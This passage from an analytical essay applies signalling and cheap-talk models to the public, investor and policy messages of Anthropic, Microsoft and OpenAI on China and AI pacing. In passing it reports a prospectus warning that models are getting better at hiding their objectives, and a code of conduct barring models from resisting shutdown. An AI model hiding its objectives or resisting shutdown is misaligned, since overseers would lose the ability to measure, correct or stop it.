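*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied these ideas to AI. Helen Toner, a co-author, was on OpenAI's board at the time. The paper defined costly signals as those for which the sender will lose something if it backs down, a definition that fits tied hands better than sunk costs. Besides Fearon's two methods, it discussed *installment costs*, which the sender continues to bear in the future, such as the cost of ongoing verification, and *reducible costs*, which the sender bears at once but can partly recover later depending on what it does. Examples of these include investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret.

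The report compared two American companies. One of them, OpenAI, had published a system card with GPT-4 that described the model's risks. Researchers liked the card, but CSET judged it less successful as a sign of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because ChatGPT's launch four months earlier had overshadowed it. In Jervis's terms, the card was a signal and the launch was an index. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, but competitors panicked, and Google created a "green lane" to get products through review faster.

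Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similarly capable. CSET counted the lost revenue as an installment cost and thought it made Anthropic's safety commitments more credible.

That judgement was reasonable in 2023, but later events have undermined it. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a highly critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic's leaders gave early staff and investors the impression that the company would not push the frontier, and then released models that it described as frontier models. Anthropic might dispute that its leaders gave that impression. But the company now competes at the frontier, so the delay, however sincere, was a poor guide to what it would do a few years later.

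Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call this sort of difficulty the *type shift* problem. They are writing about governments, whose intentions can change with an election or the temptation of new power. They ask whether the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it an overwhelming advantage.

Patell and Guest argue that sunk costs would do little good in that case. An aggressive government on its way to dominance badly wants to avoid an attack before it gets there, so it would accept any sunk cost that a peaceful government would accept, and its rivals could not tell the two apart. Tied hands are more promising, but the penalty for breaking the commitment would have to exceed everything an aggressive government hoped to gain. A country that had outgrown its rivals might not care much about its reputation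 with them. Patell and Guest call this the *power shift* problem.

Some researchers see promise in reducible costs, which a government can recover by keeping its word. For example, the United States could place assets in escrow and get them back only if it did what it promised. A company could similarly post a bond with an independent body, which would keep the money if the company broke a promise to slow down. To be believable, the bond would have to be large compared with what the company could earn by racing ahead.

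Patell and Guest stress that this is the hardest version of the problem. If China doubts that such dominance is possible, or that the United States would abuse it, much weaker reassurance might be enough. Fearon gives a reason for doubt in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), where he argues that even a large AI advantage would not let one country safely attack a nuclear-armed one. If he is right, a country would gain less from betrayal than Patell and Guest's worst case assumes, and ordinary penalties would do more to deter it.

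### A worked example

To illustrate how a cooperation message and a leadership message can combine, suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 30% chance (an invented figure) that a particular American company would accept binding limits that also applied to its Chinese competitors.

If 300 of 1,000 such companies are willing to accept limits, and 95% of the willing companies and 70% of the others call for cooperation, then 285 willing companies and 490 unwilling ones make the call. A company that calls for cooperation therefore has a 285 in 775 chance of being willing, or about 37%, up from 30% before the call. The official learns only a little, because most unwilling companies make the same call.

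Suppose that 60% of willing companies lobby for chip controls, and 95% of unwilling ones do. Of the companies that called for cooperation, about 171 willing ones and 466 unwilling ones also lobby. A company that does both therefore has about a 27% chance of being willing, slightly lower than before it did either.

A costly act would make far more difference. If 40% of willing companies and only 5% of unwilling ones would take it, that is 120 willing companies and 35 unwilling ones. The act alone would raise the official's estimate from 30% to about 77%. That would justify cooperating under the payoffs in Yoder and Haynes's version of the game, where a benign player needs better than even odds, while the two messages together would not.

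The 27% figure assumes that the messages are independent among companies of the same type. Once the official knows whether a company is willing, he learns nothing more about whether it lobbies for chip controls from hearing it call for cooperation. This assumption is probably false, since the same policy staff may write both messages. But both messages in this pair are so common that their overlap cannot vary much, and the figure stays between 25% and 28% however they are related.

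If the official treated ten calls for cooperation from one company as independent pieces of evidence, his estimate would rise from 30% to 90%. That increase would be unjustified if the later speeches only reworded the first.

Assuming that a costly act and the lobbying are independent can also exaggerate the act's value. Under that assumption, a company that did both would have about a 68% chance of being willing. But suppose most willing companies that perform the act stay out of the chip debate, so that only 10% of willing companies do both, while every unwilling company that performs the act also lobbies. The chance then falls to 46%.

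The official's view of chip controls matters too. If he accepted Amodei's argument that a lead makes cooperation more likely, he might expect 90% of willing companies to lobby for the controls, rather than 60%. The two messages would then leave him at about 36%, a little above where he started. Few Chinese officials are likely to accept that argument, so the lobbying will probably hurt the company's credibility in Beijing more than Amodei thinks it should.

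### How observers misread costly signals

The 77% estimate depends on the official knowing how rarely an unwilling company would perform the costly act. If he suspects that a quarter of unwilling companies would do it for publicity, his estimate should be 41%. If he thinks they are as likely to do it as willing companies, his estimate should stay at 30%, however much the company spent.

Laboratory evidence suggests that people respond to costly signals, but less than theory predicts. When Yoder and Haynes had people play Kydd's game, benign players identified each other best when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as Kydd had predicted. But they cooperated much less often than the model implied, and even the most credible signals left them quite unsure about their partners. Low initial trust also did more harm than the model predicted. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* tested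 sunk, tied-hands, installment and reducible costs experimentally. All four could improve credibility when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low, which is mildly encouraging for the bond idea.

Governments have more at stake than people in a laboratory, and they have intelligence agencies to help them. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) uses more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how Britain judged Nazi Germany's intentions before the Second World War and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union's. Leaders and intelligence agencies in the same government often relied on different evidence.

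Leaders gave a lot of weight to vivid personal impressions, including ones that required no sacrifice from the other side. Reagan repeatedly cited his private conversations with Mikhail Gorbachev at four summits as a reason to believe the Soviet leader wanted to reduce tensions. He also took seriously actions that did require sacrifice, especially the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan. But his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, who started out more hawkish, disagreed with him about which Soviet actions those were.

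Carter's advisers had been just as divided. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, inferred hostile intentions from Soviet involvement in the Horn of Africa, while Carter and his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, did not. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan was a major undertaking, yet it changed Carter's mind dramatically without changing Vance's.

American intelligence agencies disagreed among themselves about Soviet intentions, but they based their estimates mostly on Soviet military strength and made little use of other Soviet actions that required sacrifice. In December 1988, Gorbachev announced large, unilateral troop cuts in Eastern Europe. American assessments of the military balance did not change until late 1989, after the Soviets had begun to carry out the cuts.

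Yarhi-Milo did not assess whether these observers were right. Her cases are all Western democracies judging dictatorships, because the records of non-democratic governments were too sparse for this kind of study. How far her findings apply to Chinese officials judging American companies is therefore a guess.

If they do apply, a company faces two different audiences in Beijing. A senior leader might learn more from meeting an American chief executive than from reading a system card, but might come away with the wrong impression. Intelligence analysts would be more inclined to count chips and data centres and to measure what the models can do. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers who reacted to AlphaGo, the Go-playing system built by Google's DeepMind, consistently treated the company's capabilities as an extension of American state power. An analyst who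 thinks that way would see a frontier developer as more threatening with every model it trains, even if it decides not to sell that model.

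## Saying different things to different audiences

A frontier developer usually has several audiences, unlike the speaker in Crawford and Sobel's model, who has one listener. The *multiple-audience problem* is the difficulty of addressing listeners who want to hear different things and can each hear what the speaker tells the others.

An extra listener can make a speaker more evasive, but can also give people a reason to believe someone they would otherwise ignore.

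### A model with two listeners

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) sets out the simplest version of the problem. A speaker knows something that two listeners do not. Each listener acts on what she believes, and the speaker's payoff is the sum of what he gets from each. Since making a claim has no direct effect on anyone's payoff, a listener can believe it only if a speaker who knew it to be false would be worse off for making it.

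For an AI company, the hidden fact could be whether it would accept binding limits. The table shows two invented examples of what a company gains or loses when one or both governments come to believe it would. Zero is what the company gets from a government that believes it would not.

| Who thinks the company willing | Subversion: willing company | Subversion: unwilling company | Mutual discipline: willing company | Mutual discipline: unwilling company |
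|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing only | 3 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| Washington only | −4 | −4 | −1 | −5 |
| Both | −1 | −5 | 2 | −2 |

A company's claim to be willing is believable in any row where the number is positive for a willing company and negative for an unwilling one.

In the case that Farrell and Gibbons call *subversion*, a willing company, which wants an agreement, gains 3 if Beijing trusts it. An unwilling company loses 1 if trusted, perhaps because Beijing would ask it to sign something and it would have to refuse. Both companies would therefore tell Beijing the truth in private. But either would lose 4 by displeasing Washington. A willing company that spoke up in public would end with 3 − 4 = −1, so it stays silent, as does an unwilling one, and Beijing learns nothing.

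Under *mutual discipline*, Beijing's trust adds 3 to either company's payoff, while Washington's displeasure subtracts 1 from the willing company's payoff and 5 from the unwilling one's. In private, both companies would tell Beijing they are willing and tell Washington they are not, so neither government would believe them. A public claim to be willing brings both Beijing's trust and Washington's displeasure. The willing company would gain 2 by making it and the unwilling one would lose 2, so only the willing company makes the claim, and both governments can believe it.

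This bears directly on companies that send both messages. Suppose a company can halve Washington's displeasure by adding that America must stay ahead. In the subversion case, the willing company now gains 3 − 2 = 1 by speaking in public and the unwilling one still loses, so the leadership message has made an honest cooperation message possible. In the mutual discipline case, the unwilling company now gains 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, so it calls for cooperation too, and the call stops meaning anything. (This assumes that the leadership message does nothing to Beijing's trust, which is generous.)

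Whether a company's position is closer to subversion or to mutual discipline depends largely on what it could gain from the Chinese government by pretending to be willing to cooperate. Anthropic restricts access to its products in China, so it would gain little there by pretending, and its position looks more like subversion. A company with Chinese customers and staff would benefit from the government's goodwill whatever it privately intended, so its position is closer to mutual discipline.

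Mutual discipline works only if Washington's displeasure hurts companies that are unwilling to cooperate more than willing ones, either because they are unwilling or because of something that tends to accompany unwillingness. If some companies speak more freely only because they have fewer federal contracts to lose, Beijing will learn who their customers are but not whether they intend to cooperate.

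Farrell and Gibbons also proved that a speaker who would be honest with each listener in private would be honest with both in public. This result depends on there being only two kinds of speaker. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, added a third kind and found cases where a speaker could convey information in private but nobody could believe anything said in public. Real companies also come in more than two kinds. Some might accept limits, some might refuse them, and others might accept them only after both countries could check compliance.

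People seem to respond to the presence of a second audience. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov ran laboratory games in which a sender addressed one or two audiences. Participants conveyed more information in games where honest communication was possible in theory, and adding a second audience changed how the sender and the first audience communicated.

A speaker can also benefit from being vague. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss with two candidates for one promotion, each of whom will leave the firm if she learns she won't get it. The boss keeps both by not revealing the choice. In the mutual discipline case, suppose Beijing would trust a company that had been vague, and Washington would not object to the vagueness. Either kind of company would then get a payoff of 3 by being vague, while a willing one would get only 2 by speaking plainly. Beijing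 is unlikely to be so trusting, but employees and investors may be, and a statement supporting both international cooperation and American leadership lets each group focus on the half it prefers.

### Tailoring, segregation and contradiction

A company *tailors* its message when it holds one position but stresses different parts of it to different people, as a surgeon might discuss an operation's risks with the patient and its cost with the insurer. It *segregates* its audiences when it gives them different documents and expects each to read only its own. A company can do either without contradicting itself, in the earlier sense of making two statements that no policy could satisfy together.

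Addressing audiences separately isn't dishonest in itself. As Farrell and Gibbons point out, someone writing a reference letter may be less honest if he knows that the person it describes will read it. But separate messages make contradictions harder to catch, and they can mislead people even when they are consistent. A useful check is to compare the documents and ask what someone who had read only one would get wrong.

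### Microsoft's record

Microsoft has business to lose in both China and the United States. It opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998 and sells software and cloud services to Chinese customers, although its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June 2024 that China accounted for only about 1.5% of its revenue. It is also a major supplier to the US government. These interests conflicted in July 2025, when ProPublica reported that engineers in China were helping to maintain Microsoft's cloud systems for the Defense Department. Microsoft said within days that it would end the practice.

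Microsoft's policy statements changed considerably between 2023 and 2025. In *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (May 2023), the company proposed that a new US agency license the most capable models. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wanted companies using advanced models to follow rules similar to the safeguards that banks use against fraud. Microsoft's 2024 book, *Global Governance: Goals and Lessons for AI*, drew on the history of international bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency, both of which include China.

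In January 2025, about two weeks before Trump returned to office, Smith published *The Golden Opportunity for American AI*. He warned against slowing American companies with heavy-handed regulation and described a contest with China to supply AI to the rest of the world. In May he told a Senate committee that the outcome would depend above all on whose technology other countries adopted, and that whoever became their supplier first would be hard to displace.

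Much of this is companies tailoring their message to each audience. A company can want common safety rules and still want to outsell Chinese competitors. Similarly, Boeing and Airbus compete for large orders while their governments follow standards agreed through the International Civil Aviation Organization. Smith's leadership message is also milder than Amodei's, because it is mainly about winning customers in third countries. He accepted security restrictions on advanced chips but objected to the Biden administration's caps on how many chips American companies could send to many friendly countries.

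Smith's statements on regulation are harder to reconcile. Requiring a licence before a model can be released is one of the heaviest forms of regulation. Smith could answer that licensing a few of the most capable models would leave almost all other developers unaffected, but someone who read only the January essay would not guess that Microsoft had asked for a licensing agency. The government had changed in between, so outsiders can't easily tell whether Microsoft had changed its mind or was just addressing a new audience.

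Microsoft's AI division has also called for both caution and speed. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* called reliable containment and alignment the urgent challenge facing humanity this century. Mustafa Suleyman, who was to lead the company's new superintelligence team, told Semafor in November 2025 that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission", then added that Microsoft had to find ways of accelerating as well. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) interpreted the new team as a sign that Microsoft intended to catch up in a crowded race. A month later, Suleyman promised to stop developing any system that might "run away from us", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025). These statements are consistent if Microsoft means to go fast until it sees danger, but Suleyman's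 promise leaves Microsoft to decide what counts as danger.

In June 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies could not tell the public that AI was dangerous while asking for the resources to build it, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft CEO has a warning about the AI race*. Microsoft's own AI division had done more or less that the previous autumn. In July Nadella criticised Anthropic's restrictions on its models, according to Quartz's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella slammed Anthropic's AI model restrictions* (2026).

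Nadella responded on X on 13 September, the day after Amodei's call for pacing. Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity* quotes him welcoming the "deliberate pacing needed to get alignment right" and proposals such as embedded evaluators. This is consistent with his July complaint, since limiting who may use a finished model is different from slowing work on the next one.

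Observers disagreed about what Nadella had committed to. Parekh (2026), in the American newsletter *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, counted him among the executives who had said yes to Amodei. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid ‘Slowdown’ Debate* (2026) more cautiously reported that he supported the evaluators. The Chinese business site Huxiu was the most careful. Its article *微软开始强调“人类控制权”* (2026) said that "Microsoft supports slowing AI" would be an inaccurate summary, because Nadella still wanted AI to spread quickly and Microsoft had not paused its work on superintelligence.

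Huxiu was right that Nadella endorsed pacing as an idea without promising that Microsoft would slow down. On 14 September Microsoft also published a 37-page draft code of conduct under which its models must never resist interruption or shutdown, and the company would give up some capability to keep people in control. But Microsoft had not trained its existing models on the code, which it planned to start using in 2027. Huxiu also saw a business opportunity, because banks and hospitals will pay for tools that monitor AI agents and switch them off.

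Microsoft's support for pacing also required little sacrifice because a company that is trying to catch up has less to lose when everyone slows down, and may gain. Its large stake in OpenAI gives it a reason to oppose a slowdown, so its commercial motives are mixed. Still, a Chinese official would learn more from an offer to slow down if it came from a company in the lead.

The most serious conflict in Microsoft's record concerns who should control AI. Nadella wrote that it "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities" and needs broad representation across countries. Smith had told the Senate that the winner of the race would be hard to displace and that America should win. If most of the world came to depend on a few American suppliers, control would be concentrated in the way Nadella warned against. He might reply that customers would keep control of their own data and models, as he also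 proposed. That would help a bank in Jakarta but do little for a government that wanted a say in how fast the most capable models advance. Nadella also does not name China in the passages that Free Press Journal quotes, so his call for "broad representation" is a cooperation message only if "countries" includes China.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Farrell and Gibbons describe a two-audience problem from the inflation of the 1970s. Many American firms could have cut their taxes by adopting an accounting method that showed lower profits, but they were reluctant to do so, which puzzled economists. One explanation is that the stock market would have seen the lower profits too. The reports weren't cheap talk, because a firm's tax bill depended directly on the profit it reported, whatever anyone believed.

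US law allows investors to sue over material misstatements and omissions in a share prospectus, so a company has more reason to be accurate there than in an essay. But companies get into trouble for hiding dangers or overstating their prospects, and seldom for being too gloomy. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) points out that the warning is there because securities law requires a company to tell buyers what could go wrong. Anthropic's statements to investors about its plans are therefore better evidence of its intentions than its list of risks.

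Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, found about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300, including the possibility that AI poses "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing down the danger and trying to sound as normal as possible. Both descriptions are fair, since the warning is extraordinary for a prospectus but milder than Amodei's public estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

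As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it would bring in embedded evaluators on its own, but that the rest of its pacing proposal had to apply across the industry. This matches Amodei's September essay. Someone who had seen only headlines about his call for a slowdown might have assumed that Anthropic was already slowing down, but would have learned from the prospectus that it was not.

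The two documents treat recursive self-improvement very differently. In his September essay, Amodei gave it as his first reason for slowing down. Mowshowitz reports that in the prospectus it is the core of the business plan, under the name "closing the loop", and that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals without it. *Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* (Garfinkle, 2026) describes the filing as full of contradictions, but these two positions don't quite contradict each other. A factory owner can lobby for a law against dumping waste in the river and keep dumping it until his competitors have to stop too. Still, someone who read only the essay would underestimate how much Anthropic wants the self-improvement it proposes to limit, while the prospectus alone might give the impression that Anthropic had no objection to it.

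The prospectus also raises a practical problem for the essay. According to Parekh, Amodei thought a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the American-Soviet SALT treaties that limited nuclear missiles, was at the edge of what the United States and China could agree to. But *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that it might notice a significant acceleration in its own development only after it had happened. Nolan reports that Anthropic also told investors it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, because they are getting better at hiding their objectives. A foreign inspector would have a hard time detecting an acceleration that the company itself might miss. Risk warnings tend to be gloomy, but this one is specific, and it supports Amodei's case for putting evaluators inside the company.

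Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, a newsletter about Chinese technology, examined the discussion of China in Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic warned there that stricter regulation in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places move faster. Trump has made much the same argument against the kind of regulation that Amodei has asked for. Amodei's answer is export controls on chips, but a lobbyist could still quote the prospectus to argue against his proposals.

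In his essays, Amodei presents chip controls as protection for democracies. The prospectus also describes them as a business risk, because they have affected how manufacturers allocate chips around the world and could affect the price of computing power. Anthropic probably sacrifices little by supporting the controls, since chips that cannot go to China are available to other buyers. The risk is therefore weak evidence that the company supports them on principle.

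The export controls that have hurt Anthropic most were on its own models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access for all customers until the government relented. Parekh writes that the interruption lasted twenty days and began days after Amodei had asked the government to block dangerous AI. Anthropic warned investors that such restrictions could return, last longer or cover more models. It also disclosed that it had not always complied with export rules and had itself reported this to the government.

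Anthropic's policy papers also present distillation, or copying, by Chinese companies mainly as a threat to the American lead. In its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that copying could let competitors launch cheaper products and could also raise national security concerns. It is not improper to have both concerns, but the prospectus confirms that Anthropic has a financial stake in a policy it recommends on other grounds.

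Zhou sorts the China disclosures into five themes, none of which is cooperation on safety, and he finds the tone distinctly adversarial. He also objects that Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-supported hacking campaign in 2025 is the company's own one-sided assertion. The absence of cooperation means less than it seems, because a company wouldn't normally state its hopes in a list of risks. But Anthropic's chief executive had proposed joint limits at the Security Council a month earlier, and a Chinese official who knew the company only from this document would not suspect that.

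Anthropic told investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" regardless of how the litigation ended, and could lead customers to delay purchases or ask for extra contractual protections. The dispute began when the company refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Nolan, by October a district court had largely sided with Anthropic, an appeals panel had upheld the government's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic was asking the full court to rehear the case.

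Semafor observed in June that Anthropic's fights with the White House had mostly improved its reputation with the engineers it wanted to recruit, but had made its share offering harder to sell. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that anyone betting on companies like Anthropic should have expected the government to intervene, and predicted that it would do so again.

The government had already told its agencies to stop buying from Anthropic, but in June it showed that it could also interrupt the company's sales to everyone else. In the two-listener model, this means Anthropic still had sales to lose by displeasing Washington, and its public calls for cooperation with China are more credible because it made them despite that risk. It is hard to say how much more credible, because Anthropic also called for keeping the chip restrictions, which pleased Washington's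 China hawks.

### The slowdown call and the share sale

Amodei published his essay on 12 September, about six weeks before Anthropic's prospectus appeared. The company's shares began trading on 19 November, after it raised about $81 billion. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote that Amodei was very worried about AI but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". He also argued that the regulations Anthropic calls sensible all give it an advantage. He compared its evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the auditor in the Enron accounting scandal, because no government penalties would back them.

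People who point to the timing may be making either of two accusations. One is that the essay was advertising, since a warning that AI could soon take over the internet is also a claim that AI is extremely powerful. The timing is weak evidence for this. Amodei had given similar warnings for years while Anthropic had no shares on public sale, and the July attack on Hugging Face gave him a reason to write in September regardless of the coming share sales. Companies selling shares in a fast-growing business also don't usually propose that it grow more slowly. Parekh noted that the conversation that weekend shifted from the share sales to risk, which is not obviously what a seller would want.

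The other accusation, made by Karpf, is stronger: that Amodei did not mean what he said, or not enough to give anything up. The share sale is not the best evidence for this, because a company that will slow down only if its competitors do needs money to keep up with them in the meantime. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion, are better evidence. Anthropic must earn enough to pay for them, and slower progress would make that harder. Even if Amodei is sincere, each new contract makes it harder for the company to slow down.

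Amodei's closest reply came in a different dispute in October, when Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, asked why anyone should trust Anthropic after it had secretly circulated draft legislation to members of Congress. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026), Amodei answered that the company's strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which building the technology responsibly at the frontier raises standards elsewhere. The same reasoning could also justify the share sale, since Anthropic cannot set an example at the frontier if it cannot afford to stay there. But it does not explain why the sale could not have waited six months, and it would justify nearly any amount of fundraising.

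Anthropic told investors on the cover of its *Form S-1* (2026) that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance their financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. The founders' company will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, and an independent trust can generally choose a majority of the board. New shareholders would therefore find it hard to stop Anthropic from slowing down. But nothing in this structure requires it to slow down, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

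### Can a company still keep its audiences apart?

Saying different things to different audiences works only if they don't read each other's documents. By 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay, Huxiu had presented it to Chinese-language readers alongside Nadella's post and Microsoft's code of conduct. Zhou's analysis of the prospectus appeared two days after the filing. Translation software makes even faster reading possible, so a company that publishes a document in English for American investors should assume that Chinese analysts will read it the same day.

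Confidential documents are only slightly safer. Anthropic's draft legislation leaked, and its secrecy drew more attention than most of the company's public proposals. Calvin objected to both the bill's content and how Anthropic had handled it.

Readers partly choose which messages they see. Very few people will read 300 pages of a prospectus, and those who do look for what concerns them. Fortune's headline was about human extinction, while Zhou's newsletter concentrated on export controls and hacking. Anthropic's co-founders have also spoken to very different audiences. Jack Clark told an International Monetary Fund meeting in Bangkok that the singularity, the point at which technology outstrips its makers, had already begun. Chris Olah told Pope Leo XIV and other religious leaders about evidence that the models have internal states resembling joy and fear. According to Newsroom America,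 MIT Technology Review described the company's messaging as a master class in capturing the narrative. The speeches don't contradict each other or the prospectus, but no single audience is likely to have all of them in mind.

A government with a staff of analysts can look for statements that a company makes to every audience, especially audiences that would rather not hear them. Anthropic told both the safety community and its investors that it would not slow down alone. Beijing has good reason to believe this, because the safety community would have preferred a bolder promise. Beijing can be nearly as confident that Anthropic means to bring in outside evaluators, because Anthropic repeated that commitment to people who could sue. It can be less sure of Anthropic's offer of joint limits with China, which Anthropic has made mostly to audiences that wanted to hear it.

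If Anthropic's position resembles subversion, the company could respond by talking to Beijing privately. Farrell and Gibbons make the same point about summit meetings, where speaking in public might leave only "vacuous posturing". But private talks are becoming riskier. According to Zhou, Anthropic told investors that the US government is paying increasing attention to contacts between AI companies and Chinese state actors. A company that met Chinese officials secretly would risk displeasing Washington, which it was trying to avoid, and one that asked Washington's permission first would again be speaking to two audiences.

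## How OpenAI's position on China has changed since 2023

Over more than three years, OpenAI has called for an international authority to inspect advanced AI, for an American victory in a race with China, and for a global body that China could join. Some of these differences surely reflect the audience for each statement, as do most of the differences between Anthropic's essay and its prospectus. But those two documents appeared only six weeks apart, whereas OpenAI's statements span enough time that the company may also have changed its mind.

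### Change, tailoring and changed conditions

A company *changes its position* when it starts to want something different. If it changes only what it emphasizes, it is tailoring its message. A company with a *conditional position* follows the same rule throughout but may act differently when circumstances change, just as someone who cycles to work unless it rains can take the bus on a wet day without having changed his mind.

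Outsiders can check the date of each OpenAI statement, its audience, and whether the company ever withdrew what it had said before. If OpenAI was tailoring its message, it should have told different audiences different things in the same month. A change of position should appear as different messages to the same audience in different years, and it is most convincing when the company admits that it used to think otherwise. A conditional position is hard to recognise unless the company stated the condition beforehand, because it can always claim later that circumstances justified the shift.

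### 2023: inspection for everyone

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the United States should lead on AI rules and act first, but that effective rules would have to be global. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, as evidence that global rules could work.

Six days later Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever set out the idea for a general audience in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wanted something like the IAEA for any AI project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits and restrict how developers released their models. To coordinate the leading projects, they suggested that major governments could set up a joint project that absorbed many of the existing ones, or that everyone could agree to limit how much capabilities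 grew each year. Such a limit would be a form of pacing, a term Altman endorsed more than three years later.

The three men did not mention China, but an authority over every project above a threshold would have to cover Chinese projects, so their post implicitly called for cooperation with China.

On 10 June, Altman spoke by video to a conference held by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute. He said the stakes for global cooperation had never been higher, praised China's AI talent and asked Chinese researchers to help make advanced AI safe.

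Altman talked more about America to the senators and more about China to the Beijing audience, which looks like the ordinary way speakers adapt to their listeners. Neither audience would have been shocked by what he told the other.

### 2024 and 2025: a race to win

In June 2024, OpenAI told developers in China that it would block their access to its models from 9 July. About two weeks after the block began, Altman wrote in a Washington Post op-ed that the future of AI would be either democratic or authoritarian, with "no third option". He called for a US-led coalition of like-minded countries. According to Fortune (2024), he warned that authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to overtake America, and feared that, if they succeeded, they could force companies to hand over user data and could build new cyberweapons.

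Sam Altman aimed the op-ed at Washington. In Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), he complained that he was not seeing "the level of seriousness that this warrants" from the government. His requests included better security, more infrastructure and, according to GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, new models for global governance.

Altman had scaled back his call for international cooperation but had not dropped it. He still wrote that the United States would have to engage with China and keep up a dialogue. He also mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency, though only as one possible model, alongside a network of the government institutes that test AI models in countries such as Britain and Japan.

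In January 2025, a week before Trump's inauguration, OpenAI published an *Economic Blueprint* for the incoming administration and Congress. It described AI as a race that "America can and must win" and asked for help with chips, data, energy and talent. OpenAI warned that if the United States did not attract the roughly $175 billion waiting in global investment funds, the money would go to projects backed by China.

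OpenAI took its hardest line on China in March 2025, when it responded to a White House request for advice on an AI action plan. In a submission signed by Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, OpenAI proposed sorting countries into three tiers. China and a few countries aligned with it would be in the bottom tier, barred from American AI systems. OpenAI described DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap model had alarmed American investors in January, as state-subsidised and state-controlled. It also asked the federal government to shield AI companies from state laws and protect their right to train on copyrighted work, arguing that the race was effectively over if Chinese developers could use data that American companies could not. OpenAI would have wanted both protections even if China had no AI industry, which is a reason to treat the argument with some suspicion.

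Altman testified to the Senate again in May 2025. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*, reported that he opposed rules that might hold America back in its race with China. He told the senators that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous. Two years earlier, he had asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models.

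This is one of the clearest changes of position in the record. Altman was again addressing the Senate, though a different committee, and his request was nearly the opposite of the one he made in 2023. He had not told senators then that his support for licensing would lapse if China caught up, so it is hard to call his earlier position conditional.

### November 2025 to August 2026: the international body returns

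OpenAI's tone was softening by late 2025. That November, it wrote that the leading developers should agree on shared safety principles and look for ways to "reduce race dynamics", although it meant competition between companies rather than countries. At India's AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman returned to the IAEA comparison, saying that the world might need something similar for AI. According to dig.watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), he also told his hosts that more than 100 million people in India used ChatGPT each week and that the world's largest democracy was well suited to AI.

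OpenAI's proposals included China again on 13 May, hours before Trump met Xi in Beijing. Lehane told reporters in Washington that OpenAI would support a US-led global body with China as a member, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). The body could grow out of links between the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, and safety institutes abroad. China's membership was new, but Altman had suggested much the same structure in 2024.

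Fourteen months earlier, Lehane had signed the submission that put China in the bottom tier. He was now speaking in the same city, and White House officials were bound to see the story, so tailoring the message to different audiences explains little of the difference. He linked the two positions by saying that the United States could use its lead in AI to create the body. The 2025 lobbying would then be the first step of a plan, and creating the body the second. But OpenAI had not told the White House in 2025 that China's exclusion was temporary, so it may have thought of the second step later.

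In June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, stressed continuity in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They wrote that the company had "long believed" there should eventually be an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI projects, and that this organisation should be able to slow development when necessary. This is a fair account of what OpenAI published in 2023, and a mostly fair one for 2024, but it leaves out 2025, when OpenAI was asking the White House for something quite different.

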